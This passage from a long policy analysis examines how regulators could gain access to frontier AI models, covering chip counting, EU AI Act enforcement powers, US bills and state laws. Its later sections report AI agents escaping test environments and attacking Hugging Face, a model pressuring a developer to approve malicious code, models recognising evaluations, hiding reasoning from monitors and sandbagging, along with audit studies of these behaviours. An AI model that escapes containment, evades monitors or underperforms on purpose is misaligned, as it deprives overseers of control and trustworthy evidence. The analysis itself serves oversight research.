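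More than 30 PCAOB staff then spent nine weeks inspecting two firms' work in Hong Kong. In December 2022 the board announced that it had obtained complete access for the first time and withdrew its finding. Later that month, Congress shortened the deadline from three years to two. The access was substantive enough for inspectors to report serious deficiencies in seven of the eight audits they reviewed.

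China had good reason to believe the threat. The United States controls its own stock markets, so it did not need Russia's vote or anyone else's. The Act left the SEC little discretion to make an exception for a favoured company or to wait for better relations with Beijing. Delisting would have hurt American investors too, but many could have exchanged their shares for ones traded in Hong Kong. China could easily end the dispute by granting access that other countries had already accepted. If it signed the agreement and then obstructed the PCAOB again, the PCAOB could renew its finding and bring back the threat of delisting.

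The method had limits. Two weeks before the agreement, five large state-owned companies, including PetroChina, announced that they would leave the New York Stock Exchange, and Beijing may have preferred this to letting inspectors see their records. A government might give up more than a few listings to keep foreign inspectors away from a secret it valued as highly as a weapons programme. The United States had also tolerated China's refusal for years before Congress set a deadline.

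### Counting chips and data centres

The IAEA checks for missing plutonium by comparing how much a store holds with how much it should hold, but this method does not work for AI weights. Copying a model's weights leaves the original in place, so an inspector who finds it there learns nothing about copies elsewhere. A log might show that the weights were transferred, if nobody has tampered with it.

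Advanced AI chips are easier to count than AI models, because nobody can duplicate a chip by copying a file. To train the largest models, a country needs a great many chips in buildings that use as much electricity as a city. An inspector could compare the number of chips a manufacturer shipped with the number in use, in storage and broken. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, notes that many steps in making such chips depend on one to three companies worldwide, whereas each item of sensitive nuclear equipment has between six and 59 manufacturers.

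Belfield proposes an International AI Agency that would set standards, check compliance and help countries share the benefits of AI. National regulators would require developers to report large training runs in advance, and might later require approval for them. The regulators would also collect reports on how the biggest data centres used their chips. The agency would compare countries' rules and practices, monitor compliance remotely, and eventually send auditors into data centres to check for tampering.

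An auditor can monitor chips remotely by sending randomly chosen ones a mathematical problem with a short deadline. A chip that is busy training a model may not return the solution in time. The auditor learns whether a chip seems to be in use but nothing about the computation, so the developer's secrets are protected. A missed deadline could also result from a fault or permitted work, so someone would have to investigate.

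Belfield adds a Secure Chips Agreement to give countries a reason to comply. Manufacturers would give each advanced chip a unique identity, and a registry would record who held it. Countries could import these chips only if the agency had certified their regulation. Withholding chips resembles the delisting threat more than a referral to the Security Council, because the countries that control the supply could stop shipments themselves.

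Belfield answers critics who say software is too intangible for such an agency by pointing to the machinery needed to train it. This argument is persuasive for large training runs but not for what happens after training. The agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on computers that OpenAI was entitled to own, so an inspector who counted every chip would have found no discrepancy. Chip counts could help reveal a secret project, but an examiner would still need logs and access to models to find out whether a known project was dangerous.

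The scheme also depends on the largest models continuing to need enormous computing power in a few places. Belfield acknowledges that the case for it would be much weaker if better methods reduced that need or if developers could spread training across many small sites. Chips that a country had already imported would also keep working after it expelled the inspectors. The country would gradually fall behind as others bought newer chips, but it might have years to use the ones it had.

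The countries with the most chips are the hardest to threaten with a cutoff. The United States is home to many leading developers and dominates chip design, and it is unlikely to deny chips to itself. China can make some of its own, and each improvement in its factories weakens the threat. The nuclear treaty has a similar gap. The five states it recognises as nuclear powers do not have to accept full safeguards and allow only the inspections they volunteer for. An AI inspection agency that exempted the leading AI powers in the same way would leave out the developers that most need examining.

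Managed access could ease some objections to data-centre inspections by letting auditors check serial numbers, wiring and power use without reading customers' files. But governments also use data centres for military and intelligence work, and after the attacks on Iran they may be wary of giving an international body a list of the most important ones. Belfield expects such bodies to take years or decades to build, starting with cooperation between national testing institutes. They were also to be based partly on American reporting rules, which are no longer in force.

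### What could compel a developer abroad

Until such an agency exists, a government that wants to examine a foreign developer can ask the developer's own government for help or threaten to withhold something the developer needs. If the developer sells its models, the obvious threat is the loss of customers. The EU already applies its AI rules to foreign companies that offer models there, so a developer with a large European business has much the same reason to cooperate as a Chinese company with shares listed in New York.

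The threat has less effect on a developer that gives its weights away, because it may earn little from the release and a ban would not remove copies already downloaded. The government would need to threaten another part of the company's business. Alibaba, for example, has published the weights of many models, but it also has American shareholders and sells cloud services abroad. DeepSeek, which was backed by a Chinese hedge fund, had no foreign listing to lose when it published the weights of its R1 model in January 2025. Restrictions on chips could still make it harder for such a company to train new models, but they would not affect those it has already released.

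Open release solves part of the access problem, because a regulator in any country can download the weights and examine them without the developer's consent. The regulator would still lack the developer's internal records and any stronger model the developer has not released.

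## Laws that order developers to open their models

The strongest models are mostly closed, so a regulator that wants to examine one needs either the developer's consent or a law that compels access. The European Union has such a law, the AI Act. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has had the power to enforce the Act's rules on general-purpose models, which can do many different kinds of task. Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) lists access to models among the new powers, along with requests for information, orders to reduce risks, and fines. In the United States, two bills in Congress would subject developers to examination in different ways, but neither had become law by early December.

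The Act also binds foreign companies that offer models in the EU. Its heaviest duties concern models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 calculations. According to Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act enforcement starts with AI lab security requests*, developers of such models must evaluate them, assess and reduce their risks, report serious incidents, and secure both the model and its hardware. Developers have had these duties since August 2025, but for the first year the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises them, could only hold what the Commission calls technical compliance dialogues.

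### Requests for information

The Commission would normally start by asking for information. The current text of Article 91 lets it request the documents that the Act requires developers to keep, and anything else it needs to judge whether they are complying. With each request, it must state the legal basis and purpose, specify what it wants, set a deadline, and warn of the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. A developer's lawyers may answer for it, but the developer remains responsible for anything they leave out.

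An American agency that gets an evasive answer to a subpoena has to persuade a judge to enforce the subpoena. The European Commission can fine the developer without going to court. The developer must then sue in the EU's courts if it wants to overturn the fine, which matters when a company would like to wait out an inquiry. The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* points out that refusing a request can by itself bring a fine, even if the developer has broken no other rule. But the Commission still has to notice that an answer is incomplete, and it is no better placed than Alabama or California to identify records it has never seen.

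Article 91 applies only to the developer, so the Commission cannot use it to question a particular engineer or to demand logs directly from a contractor such as Irregular, Anthropic's testing partner. The AI Office has opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers, according to the Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*. Employees might use them to report some of what they know, if they are willing to take the risk.

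Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, notes that the Commission has promised to place more trust in companies that sign its voluntary code of practice, and to send more frequent and detailed requests to those that don't. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have signed, but Meta has not.

### Orders for access to a model

Article 92 lets the AI Office evaluate a model for two purposes, after consulting a board of national representatives. The first is to check whether the developer is obeying the Act, when requests for information have not produced enough. The second is to investigate a systemic risk, in particular after a warning from the Scientific Panel, a body of independent experts, and this doesn't require a request for information first. In either case, the Commission can demand access through an API, the interface through which customers' software uses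 a model, or by other technical means, "including source code".

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), in force since 10 August, makes it much harder for a developer to answer such a demand by offering only the access that any paying customer gets. Article 2 requires each decision to specify the technical means, the components, the conditions and the deadline. The access may include the model's weights, its source code, the infrastructure that hosts it, and the ability to inspect and change the system's state while someone interacts with the model. It may extend to every level of access the developer gives its own employees.

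A specific order is harder to evade than a vague one, but the Commission has to know enough about a company's systems to write it. The AI Office can reduce this problem by first holding a "structured dialogue" with the developer about its internal tests, safeguards and procedures. The clause on employees' access may help more, because it would let the Commission ask for everything that, for example, a senior safety researcher at the company can open, without knowing the name of each tool. A developer might object that such an order does not specify the components, and no court has yet considered this objection.

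An evaluator who can change a system's state can run experiments that are impossible through a chat window, such as pausing an agent halfway through a task, altering its instructions or stored notes, and letting it continue. With the July models, for instance, an evaluator could have changed the information the agents had about the automatic scorer and seen whether they still attacked Hugging Face. But OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted its research model by late July, and Article 2 does not require developers to keep a retired model in working order in case the Commission asks for it.

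Developers must also make sure that no technical or other constraint materially impedes the evaluation. The Commission can set minimum standards for how fast a model responds and how many requests it can handle. Without such standards, a developer could formally grant full access but let evaluators ask only a few hundred questions a day. Goyal and colleagues' simulated audits suggest that such a limit could seriously impair an evaluation. The regulation does not settle who pays for the computing, which could be expensive, as it was for METR's short investigation at OpenAI.

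The European Commission can tell a developer to switch off any logging that could record what the evaluators do, to the extent needed to protect the evaluation's integrity and confidentiality. A developer that could read the evaluators' questions might guess what they suspected, or train its next model to give the right answers. The developer's internal agents might also read the logs.

With the logs switched off, the developer would have no record of how an agent broke out during an evaluation, and could not check whether an evaluator was responsible if someone later leaked the weights. The Commission could avoid this by keeping its own logs, though the regulation does not require it to. The Commission would also struggle to confirm that the developer had switched off all logging, because the machines would usually belong to the developer or its cloud provider.

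A developer that doesn't want to hand over its weights could challenge the implementing regulation itself. Article 92 mentions APIs and source code but not weights, and the Commission may not use an implementing regulation to expand a power that the EU's legislators gave it. The Commission would reply that the Article already covers "further appropriate technical means and tools" and that source code is only an example. The Commission's reading seems better, because an evaluator could learn very little about how a model behaves from source code without weights.

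### Who carries out the evaluation

The AI Office will probably need outside help. Christoph describes its unit for models with systemic risk as small, and cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain that recommended at least 160 staff for supervising general-purpose models by 2030. The Commission can directly appoint evaluators from the Scientific Panel, a group of 60 experts, most of whom work in academia according to the European Commission's *AI Scientific Panel*. It can also choose evaluators from a list that it compiles after an open call, or hire them through its ordinary procurement rules.

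When the Commission judges an expert's independence, it must consider any ownership, management, staff or resources the expert shares with a developer, any earlier appointments by the Commission, and any contracts with developers over at least the previous 12 months. None of these automatically disqualifies an expert. A strict ban on such contracts would have ruled out Apollo Research and Transluce, which have agreements with OpenAI, and perhaps METR. An academic who has never worked with a developer would be easier to defend as independent, but might take weeks to learn what METR's staff already know about how these companies operate.

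Developers may object to an expert but cannot veto one. The Commission may dismiss an expert if a developer's evidence "manifestly and unequivocally" proves that the expert does not qualify. In OpenAI's voluntary pilot with Transluce, by contrast, OpenAI approves its own examiners. The Commission's experts must keep what they learn confidential and maintain adequate security throughout their appointment, because a stolen copy of the weights could do more harm than the problems the evaluation was meant to find.

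### Orders to fix or withdraw a model

Under Article 93, the Commission can then demand that a developer comply with the Act's rules on documentation, copyright and representation in the EU. If an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern" about a risk, the Commission can demand measures to reduce it. It can also demand that the developer restrict a model's availability, withdraw it from the market or recall it. If the developer offers to reduce a systemic risk during a structured dialogue, the Commission can make the offer binding and close the matter. Christoph compares this to EU competition law, under which companies often settle cases by promising to change their behaviour.

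The clause on compliance refers to Articles 53 and 54 of the Act but omits Article 55, which contains the duties to assess and reduce systemic risks and to keep models secure. So the Commission would apparently have to evaluate a model before it could demand that the developer make a specific fix to a leaky test environment. The clause on withdrawing a model, however, requires only that the step be necessary and appropriate. The Commission could try to threaten withdrawal to get the repair made sooner, but a court would presumably want strong evidence before letting it take a widely used model off the market.

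Article 5 of the implementing regulation lets the Commission order interim measures before it opens formal proceedings if there is an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or other public interests that the Act protects. The Commission needs only a prima facie finding that the developer has broken the Act, meaning that the evidence looks sufficient at first sight. The regulation's only example is keeping a model off the market, which would not have stopped a test of an unreleased model. The wording allows other orders, perhaps including one to halt a test. But Articles 92 and 93 do not mention interim measures, so a developer could again argue that the Commission had given itself a new power.

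Developers get more time to defend themselves when the Commission proposes a fine. It must first send them its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written reply, which may run to 50 pages plus annexes. The developer can then see every document the findings mention, with other companies' secrets removed. Named outside lawyers and technical experts can usually see the full file without those cuts, but they may not show it to their client. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 94 Procedural Rights of Economic Operators of the General-Purpose AI Model* describes a further safeguard, which extends the rights in the EU's product-surveillance law to AI developers. These rights normally include at least ten working days to comment before an authority takes a measure, though it can skip this step in urgent cases.

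The Commission has five years from the conduct in question to impose a fine. Each request for information or access restarts this period, up to ten years in total, not counting time spent in court. A developer therefore cannot escape a fine just by stalling for a year or two.

### Can the Commission enter by force?

Articles 91 to 93 give the Commission no right to enter a model developer's premises. When it orders access to hosting infrastructure, it relies on the developer to provide that access. If the developer refuses, the Commission can fine it or restrict its models, but cannot send officials to the data centre.

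The Commission has more power over AI systems, meaning products such as chatbots that companies build on models. Amendments that took effect on 27 July 2026 (Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026) added Article 75a, which gives the Commission's AI Office all the powers of a national market surveillance authority over the systems it supervises (Future of Life Institute's *Article 75a*). These powers include on-site inspections, according to CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force*. The Office supervises systems whose developer also made the underlying model, which could include ChatGPT. An inspector examining ChatGPT at OpenAI's European offices might well see evidence about the underlying model, but OpenAI would probably dispute whether the Commission could use that evidence in a case about the model.

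Even then, the Commission's officials probably could not force their way in themselves. The EU's Court of Justice held in *Hoechst* (1989) that in competition cases they need the help of national authorities to overcome a company's resistance. They would have no police to call on in San Francisco, where OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters.

Even after inspectors enter a company's premises, they may not get the information they need. In December 2025 the Commission made an unannounced four-day inspection in Ireland of the shopping platform Temu, under the EU's rules on foreign subsidies. Patašiūtė and Prakapavičius (2026) report that by July the Commission had reached a preliminary view that Temu failed to hand over information about its computer systems, management and business records. An AI developer could resist in a similar way, since the inspectors would depend on its staff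 to find the right systems and log them in.

### The first requests

The Commission began enforcement with a survey. The news service MLex reported that by 26 August the Commission had sent questions about safety, security and training to more than 30 AI companies in the United States, Europe and Asia. The subjects included protection against theft and the access that companies give to outside evaluators.

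OpenAI and Anthropic had meanwhile voluntarily given the AI Office some documents about the summer's incidents. According to a Euronews report summarised in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), the Office considered them insufficient and sent both companies formal requests. On 9 October the Scientific Panel held a special meeting on losses of control over AI models. The Commission's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, told the panel that the first requests to leading developers were about whether their models run in environments that the models cannot break out of. The meeting may prove important because a formal warning from the panel would give the AI Office a strong basis for evaluating a model.

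In early December, a spokesperson told Bloomberg that the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies. Bloomberg's sources expected formal proceedings in December or January, Stanciuc reports. They also said the Commission wanted to know whether the breaches had affected any organisation based in the EU. Formal proceedings could lead to a fine, but they would not in themselves give the Commission access to a model. The Commission would need a separate decision on access, which it can issue before proceedings begin. It has not announced such a decision for any model.

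After four months, the Commission has publicly used only the mildest of its powers, though not necessarily out of timidity. Its small staff has to read two large companies' answers, and a court would be more likely to uphold an order for access if the Commission had first shown that asking questions was not enough. Christoph points to the EU's Digital Services Act, under which the Commission opened cases against large platforms within months but imposed no fines in the first year. At that pace, OpenAI and Anthropic may replace every model involved in the July incidents before the Commission finishes investigating them.

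### The research exemption

The Commission may also have to show that the AI Act covers the incidents. Article 2 exempts research, testing and development before a developer puts a model on the market or into service. It also exempts models that a developer makes and uses solely for scientific research.

Lawyers who read the exemption broadly point out that both companies' models broke out during tests. Their argument is strongest for OpenAI's internal research model, which the company never planned to sell. One of the Act's introductory recitals supports them, suggesting that the rules don't cover a developer's own model if it is used purely for internal processes that are not essential to a product or service, and if this does not affect people's rights. The Commission might argue that the last condition is not met, because the agents took some private data from Hugging Face.

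People familiar with the Commission's thinking gave Bloomberg a narrower reading of the exemption, under which the incidents could count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. Article 55 supports this reading because it requires developers of models with systemic risk to deal with risks that stem from "development" as well as from sale and use. The word "development" would add little if everything before release were exempt. The Commission has an even stronger argument about any model that was already on sale when the developer tested it, since the exemption covers only testing before release. This could matter for Anthropic, whose most serious incident involved an older model.

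The exemption doesn't cover "testing in real world conditions", which the Act defines as a temporary trial of a system for its intended purpose, outside a laboratory or simulation, to collect data. The agents' accidental escape into the real world doesn't fit that definition well. *EU AI Act Research Exemptions Under Scrutiny*, which discusses medical AI, finds that the line between the laboratory and the real world is blurred, and warns that developers could exploit this, for example by feeding live data into a simulated environment.

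On balance, the Commission has a good case under the Act's text against the broad reading for models on the market, but a doubtful one for models that never leave the company. It may not need to win the doubtful case, because OpenAI sells other models with systemic risk, and the Commission could treat the July attack as evidence of how carefully the company assesses and contains those. But if the courts adopt the broad reading, a developer could probably refuse an Article 92 request to open an unreleased model, even one as capable as the model behind the attack.

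### Two bills in Congress

The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, a US Senate bill proposed by Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, would create a testing programme in the Department of Energy for systems whose training took more than 10^26 calculations. On request, developers would have to give the department whatever the programme needed, which could include code, training data, weights and details of how they trained the system. Nobody could release such a system without complying. The department would run classified tests, including attacks by skilled testers and "blind" evaluations, and would report the risks to the developer and the programme's lessons to Congress.

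This bill would cover unreleased models more clearly than the EU's law does, because it would apply as soon as a company took steps to begin a large enough training run. A company banned from releasing a model could still use it internally, but would face daily fines for refusing to hand over the weights. The bill has much less procedural detail than the EU's law, and does not specify how the Energy Department must protect weights, how long a developer has to respond, or how the developer can contest a demand. The senators may have chosen the department because it already guards nuclear-weapons secrets, but a developer would want more assurance than that.

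The Senate referred the bill to its commerce committee on 29 September 2025, the day it was introduced, and has not passed it. The bill will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027 unless both houses pass it first.

The FRONTIER Act, which Representative Jay Obernolte introduced in July 2026, would leave most of the examining to private organisations. Its sponsors separated it from a broader proposal, the Great American AI Act, according to Baeza Garcia's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (2026). It had five original cosponsors from both parties, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). The House has not passed it either, and it faces the same January deadline.

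The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill in the US House of Representatives, would divide developers by size. It defines a "very large" developer as one that, over three years, took in more than $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion on AI development. Each very large developer would have to hire a federally licensed "independent verification organization" to assess whether it was keeping catastrophic risks acceptably low. Risks would be acceptable if a model's expected benefits outweighed them, which two competent verifiers might judge very differently.

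Verifiers would have access to unredacted materials, records and assessments "at any time", according to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary*. METR had no such right when it examined OpenAI and Anthropic. But the summary does not mention access to weights or running the model. As with Alabama's subpoena, how much could be examined would depend largely on whether "materials" includes a working model.

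The developer would choose its verifier, so the verifier might hesitate to upset a client. The bill tries to counter this by requiring licensed verifiers to prove their independence from the industry. A verifier could also lose its licence if a model it had approved turned out to be too dangerous. It could keep the licence if it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate fix that the developer failed to make, which gives verifiers a good reason to record the problems they find.

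If a verifier found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to tell the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Secretary could then suspend the model's development, release or internal use for up to 45 days on a preliminary finding and 90 days on a full one. The power over internal use would fill the largest gap in the EU's law. But the July attack on Hugging Face might not have met the bill's definition of catastrophe, which requires a foreseeable risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from one incident. The Secretary would have to argue that agents capable of that attack could soon do something far worse.

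A less obvious weakness is that officials could raise the size thresholds by regulation but not lower them. If someone found a way to train a dangerous model cheaply enough to fall below the thresholds, only Congress could bring its developer under the rules.

### State laws

State laws on frontier AI, meaning the most advanced models, mostly require developers to publish and report. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and to follow it. They must also publish a report on each new frontier model and regularly send the state's emergency office a summary of their assessments of the risks from using models internally. They have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The law also protects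 employees who report catastrophic dangers.

New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, is similar but gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident. It takes effect in January 2027 and creates an oversight office in the state's Department of Financial Services, which already examines banks. Illinois's SB 315 adds the yearly outside audit that Charnock and colleagues describe. The auditor sees more than the public does, but is a contractor hired by the company it audits.

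Neither California's law nor New York's lets an official order a developer to open a model. Their definitions also limit which incidents developers must report. Under California's SB 53, loss of control over a model counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or injury, so OpenAI might not have had to report the July attack on that ground. A model deceiving its developer to get around controls can also count, but only if the deception shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. The FRONTIER Act would require developers to report any loss of control, whether or not anyone was hurt.

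The federal bill would also block new state rules on transparency, audits and incident reports for frontier models, and its summary names the California, New York and Illinois laws as examples. The bill would preserve laws that apply to businesses in general, so California's lawsuit and Alabama's inquiry could probably continue. States would lose their specialised powers, but their attorneys general could opt in to receive federal reports and help enforce the federal rules.

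### Existing federal powers and the voluntary review

The federal government may not need a new law to demand some of this information. The Defense Production Act, which the Commerce Department used for its reporting rules in 2024, also lets the president inspect a company's records, premises and property and take sworn testimony. The inspection must help administer the Act, which concerns "national defense". *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models* notes that Congress has repeatedly widened that term. A model is arguably property, so officials could try to use this power to examine one, though there is no precedent for doing so.

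They would also have to show that the power remained in force after the Act's authorisation ended in September 2025. The section on inspections is worded to continue for two years after the Act lapses, but a developer could argue that it expired with the rest of the Act.

For now, the US government relies mainly on consent. An executive order of 2 June 2026 invited developers to let the government examine advanced models for up to 30 days before release, with a focus on hacking and national security. The order states that it is not intended to create a licence or approval requirement. According to the law firm HSF Kramer, developers can decline to take part, and by late June the government had not published the procedures or defined which models it wanted to see. The order also does not require participating developers to delay a release because of what the government finds.

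The government's actions later that month made the invitation seem less voluntary. Anthropic had given officials an early look at its Fable 5 model and worked with them to reduce its risks. Days after the public release, the Commerce Department used export controls to bar all foreign nationals from accessing the model, citing reports that users could get around its safeguards. The department gave Anthropic 90 minutes to comply. Anthropic could not tell which users were American, so it disabled the model worldwide. The department lifted the controls on 30 June.

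No European procedure has yet moved nearly as fast. But export controls stop people from using a model and do not give an examiner a right to look inside it. They also have little force against a developer that has published its weights, because the rules generally exempt software that is already public. The episode also made it unclear what a developer gains by cooperating, since Anthropic had agreed to the early review and still had to switch off its model. The administration could argue that refusing would have gone worse, but it has published no rule from which a developer could know that in advance.

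## Testing a model that may behave differently under examination

An examiner with full legal access to a model can still get a false picture of it. The model may recognise a test and behave better than usual. It may deliberately do badly on tests of dangerous skills, which researchers call sandbagging. It may also reason without writing its reasoning down, so the examiner sees its actions but no explanation for them. These problems call for different kinds of access, and an order that covers only "the model" may not provide them.

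### Recognising a test

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, tests many models before their release. Its report *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2 December 2026) says that several properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening. In 96% of runs of one AISI test, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that evaluators were reading it, according to *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026) by the Chinese news site 凤凰网科技.

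A model can consider the possibility that it is being tested and still behave as it otherwise would, so the 96% figure is less damning than it looks. Anthropic has tried to measure how often the suspicion affects a model's choices, using tools that read the model's internal activity and an AI judge that then scores each test transcript. In 43% of the transcripts for Mythos 5.2, the judge found that the model had treated the situation as a test and that this had shaped a real choice. For three other Claude models, the figure was between 32% and 36%. But as cheema points out in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026), Anthropic gave little or no estimate of how those choices changed the model's behaviour, for better or worse.

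A model that suspects it is being tested may behave better, or it may behave worse because it thinks no real person will get hurt. In July 2026, during one of AISI's hacking tests, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the test. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) describes how the model pressured a software developer to approve malicious code.

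Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the test in simulation. Mythos 5 often concluded, for unsound reasons, that its targets were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. The researchers advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when a model has written that it believes nothing is real.

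Good behaviour is harder to interpret. Newer models behaved better than Mythos 5, but XenoSpectrum reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether this was because they were better trained or because they recognised the evaluation. More tests of the same kind would not settle this. An examiner with the weights could try suppressing the internal activity associated with suspecting a test, then see whether the model behaves worse. Anthropic did this with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, and some kinds of misbehaviour became more common. The method depends on how well the examiner can locate the right activity, and Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes.

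### Reasoning that never reaches the transcript

A model's written reasoning has been one of the most useful things for an examiner to read. Korbak and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, called it a fragile opportunity because models may not keep reasoning in readable text.

AISI tested how well models solve mathematics problems without written working. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, compared with about six minutes for the best earlier model. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon*, which uses a wider set of tasks, puts the figure at probably 15 to 40 minutes. The same researchers had predicted, using data up to April 2026, that models might pass seven minutes by 2028. Mathematics is only a rough guide to other kinds of thinking, but a model that can do this much unwritten work might also be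 able to plan a simple deception without writing the plan down.

Recent models are also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when AISI tells them to, though they struggle to do so over tens of thousands of words. OpenAI found that models of Astra's class could evade its monitors of written reasoning, mostly in tests where it had told them to try. Neither result shows how often models do either without being told to.

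In another AISI test, models tried to escape a weak simulated test environment while a monitor watched their actions but could not read their reasoning. Almost half of the attempts by Mythos 5.2 succeeded without setting off an alarm, compared with fewer than 15% for earlier models. But Mythos 5.2 refused to try in nearly two-thirds of runs, so it escaped unnoticed in only about one run in six. 凤凰网科技 reports that the monitor caught nearly all attempts that required the most complicated actions. AISI still considers monitoring useful.

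Rein (2026), in *AI systems could cover up misbehavior*, reports that recent incidents left plenty of evidence in models' reasoning and in logs, and that models still seem relatively bad at hiding what they have done from human reviewers. This may not last. AISI's technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* by Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), found that some of the properties that oversight depends on were weakening faster than AISI had expected. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) proposes that developers regularly publish a few indicators of how far people can still rely on a model's written reasoning. A regulator could demand the same indicators before deciding how much weight to give a transcript.

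### Underperforming on purpose

A model that hides a dangerous skill could pass a safety test and reach the public with too few safeguards. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) tested whether examiners could catch such a model. One team prepared five models for the other to examine. Two did worse on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password. The other three performed normally but had odd habits, such as overusing double negatives, which the first team had added to mislead the examiners.

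The second team did not know which models were sandbagging. It had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try different prompts and examine internal activity, but could not train the models. It judged only one of the five correctly, missing one of the sandbaggers and wrongly flagging all three models that were not sandbagging. Reading transcripts helped little because the first team had trained its sandbaggers to imitate a weaker model.

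In a second round, the examiners had another 80 person-hours and could train the models. Training on a single correct example of a test task was enough to bring out a sandbagging model's full ability. But the same training sometimes improved models that were not sandbagging, and the examiners still judged only two of the five models correctly.

This result is better for a regulator than the score suggests, because a regulator mainly needs to know what a model can do and can find that out without proving that the model was holding back. However, the tests had clear right answers, and a correct example is harder to write for an open-ended task such as planning an attack. Taylor and colleagues also warn that a model that underperforms because of its own goals may be harder to restore to full performance than one with a password.

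### What deeper access buys

The sandbagging game compared examiners with and without permission to train a model. Goyal and colleagues tested more levels of access in their simulated audits. At the lowest level, the auditor saw only a model's final answer. The next level added the raw score or word probabilities behind the answer. Further levels revealed the model's hidden layers, the successive stages of its internal calculation, starting with the one closest to the output. They measured computing power by the size of the neural network that did the auditing. They ran every combination of access, queries and computing power 64 times for each of three tasks.

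| Audit task | Models audited | Queries | Size of auditing network (parameters) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimating how differently a classifier treats two groups | 1,650 small classifiers | 4 to 100 per estimate | 500 to 200,000 |
| Catching a developer who substitutes answers | 1,500 small classifiers | 1 to 1,400 per model | 500 to 100,000 |
| Detecting lies | Mistral 24B, Gemma 27B, Llama 70B and Qwen 72B | 100 to 3,000 per model | About 1,200 to 30,000 |

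In the first task, the auditor estimated the difference between a classifier's average predictions for two groups. Larger auditing networks reduced the average error by 0.02 to 0.10, and for all but the smaller networks, more queries reduced it by 0.04 to 0.10. Seeing inside the model reduced it by only 0.01 to 0.03. That makes sense, because an auditor with enough outputs can estimate the difference from them alone.

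In the second task, the auditor sent a query and a dishonest developer returned the model's answer to a different input, chosen to look plausible. The researchers scored the auditor by how often it would rate a random substituted answer as more suspicious than a random honest one, so 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. An auditor that saw only final answers scored about 0.5, however many queries it made and however large its network was. On average, seeing the model's raw score behind the answer added 0.08 to the auditor's score, the last hidden layer another 0.06, the middle layer almost nothing, and the first layer 0.05. Making more than about 100 queries per model brought little further benefit.

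Even when auditors could see every layer, the average was only about 0.7, although that includes auditors with very few queries. Auditors who saw only the final answers could not make up for it with any number of queries, which is a strong argument against an access order that grants only those answers. These classifiers were tiny, and substituting a convincing answer from a large language model might be easier or harder.

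Lie detection, the only task that used large language models, gave the most complicated results. The auditor learned from lies that the researchers had instructed the models to tell. Access to the hidden layer closest to the output raised the auditor's score by 0.13 on average, and each deeper layer added 0.01 or less. The auditor scored 0.90 with 3,000 transcripts and no hidden layers, 0.92 with 100 transcripts and one hidden layer, and 0.98 with 3,000 transcripts and one hidden layer. A network 25 times larger added at most 0.035 when transcripts were plentiful.

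Auditors who saw only the text of the replies scored 0.91 on Gemma but 0.78 on Mistral, the only model where access to deeper layers kept improving scores. A regulator that set a standard level of access based on Gemma might ask for too little from the developer of a model like Mistral.

Scores fell sharply when the auditors were tested on kinds of lie they had not been trained on. With the most data and full access, the average dropped from 0.99 to 0.67. In one of the new settings, a model gave a different answer under pressure than in neutral conditions, which is close to sandbagging. The auditors did no better than guessing in that setting, scoring 0.49 on Llama and 0.47 on Mistral. More training data often made results on new lies slightly worse, probably because the auditors had learned one kind of lie too well. An examiner will rarely know in advance what kind of lie to expect, so 0.67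 is a more realistic planning figure than 0.99.

The hidden-objective exercise that Goyal and colleagues cite, a 2025 auditing game by Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, is better evidence for the value of deeper access. But the successful team had both the weights and the training data, so the result alone does not show which of them explains its success. A regulator that wants the same chance of success should ask for both.

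### What an access order should ask for

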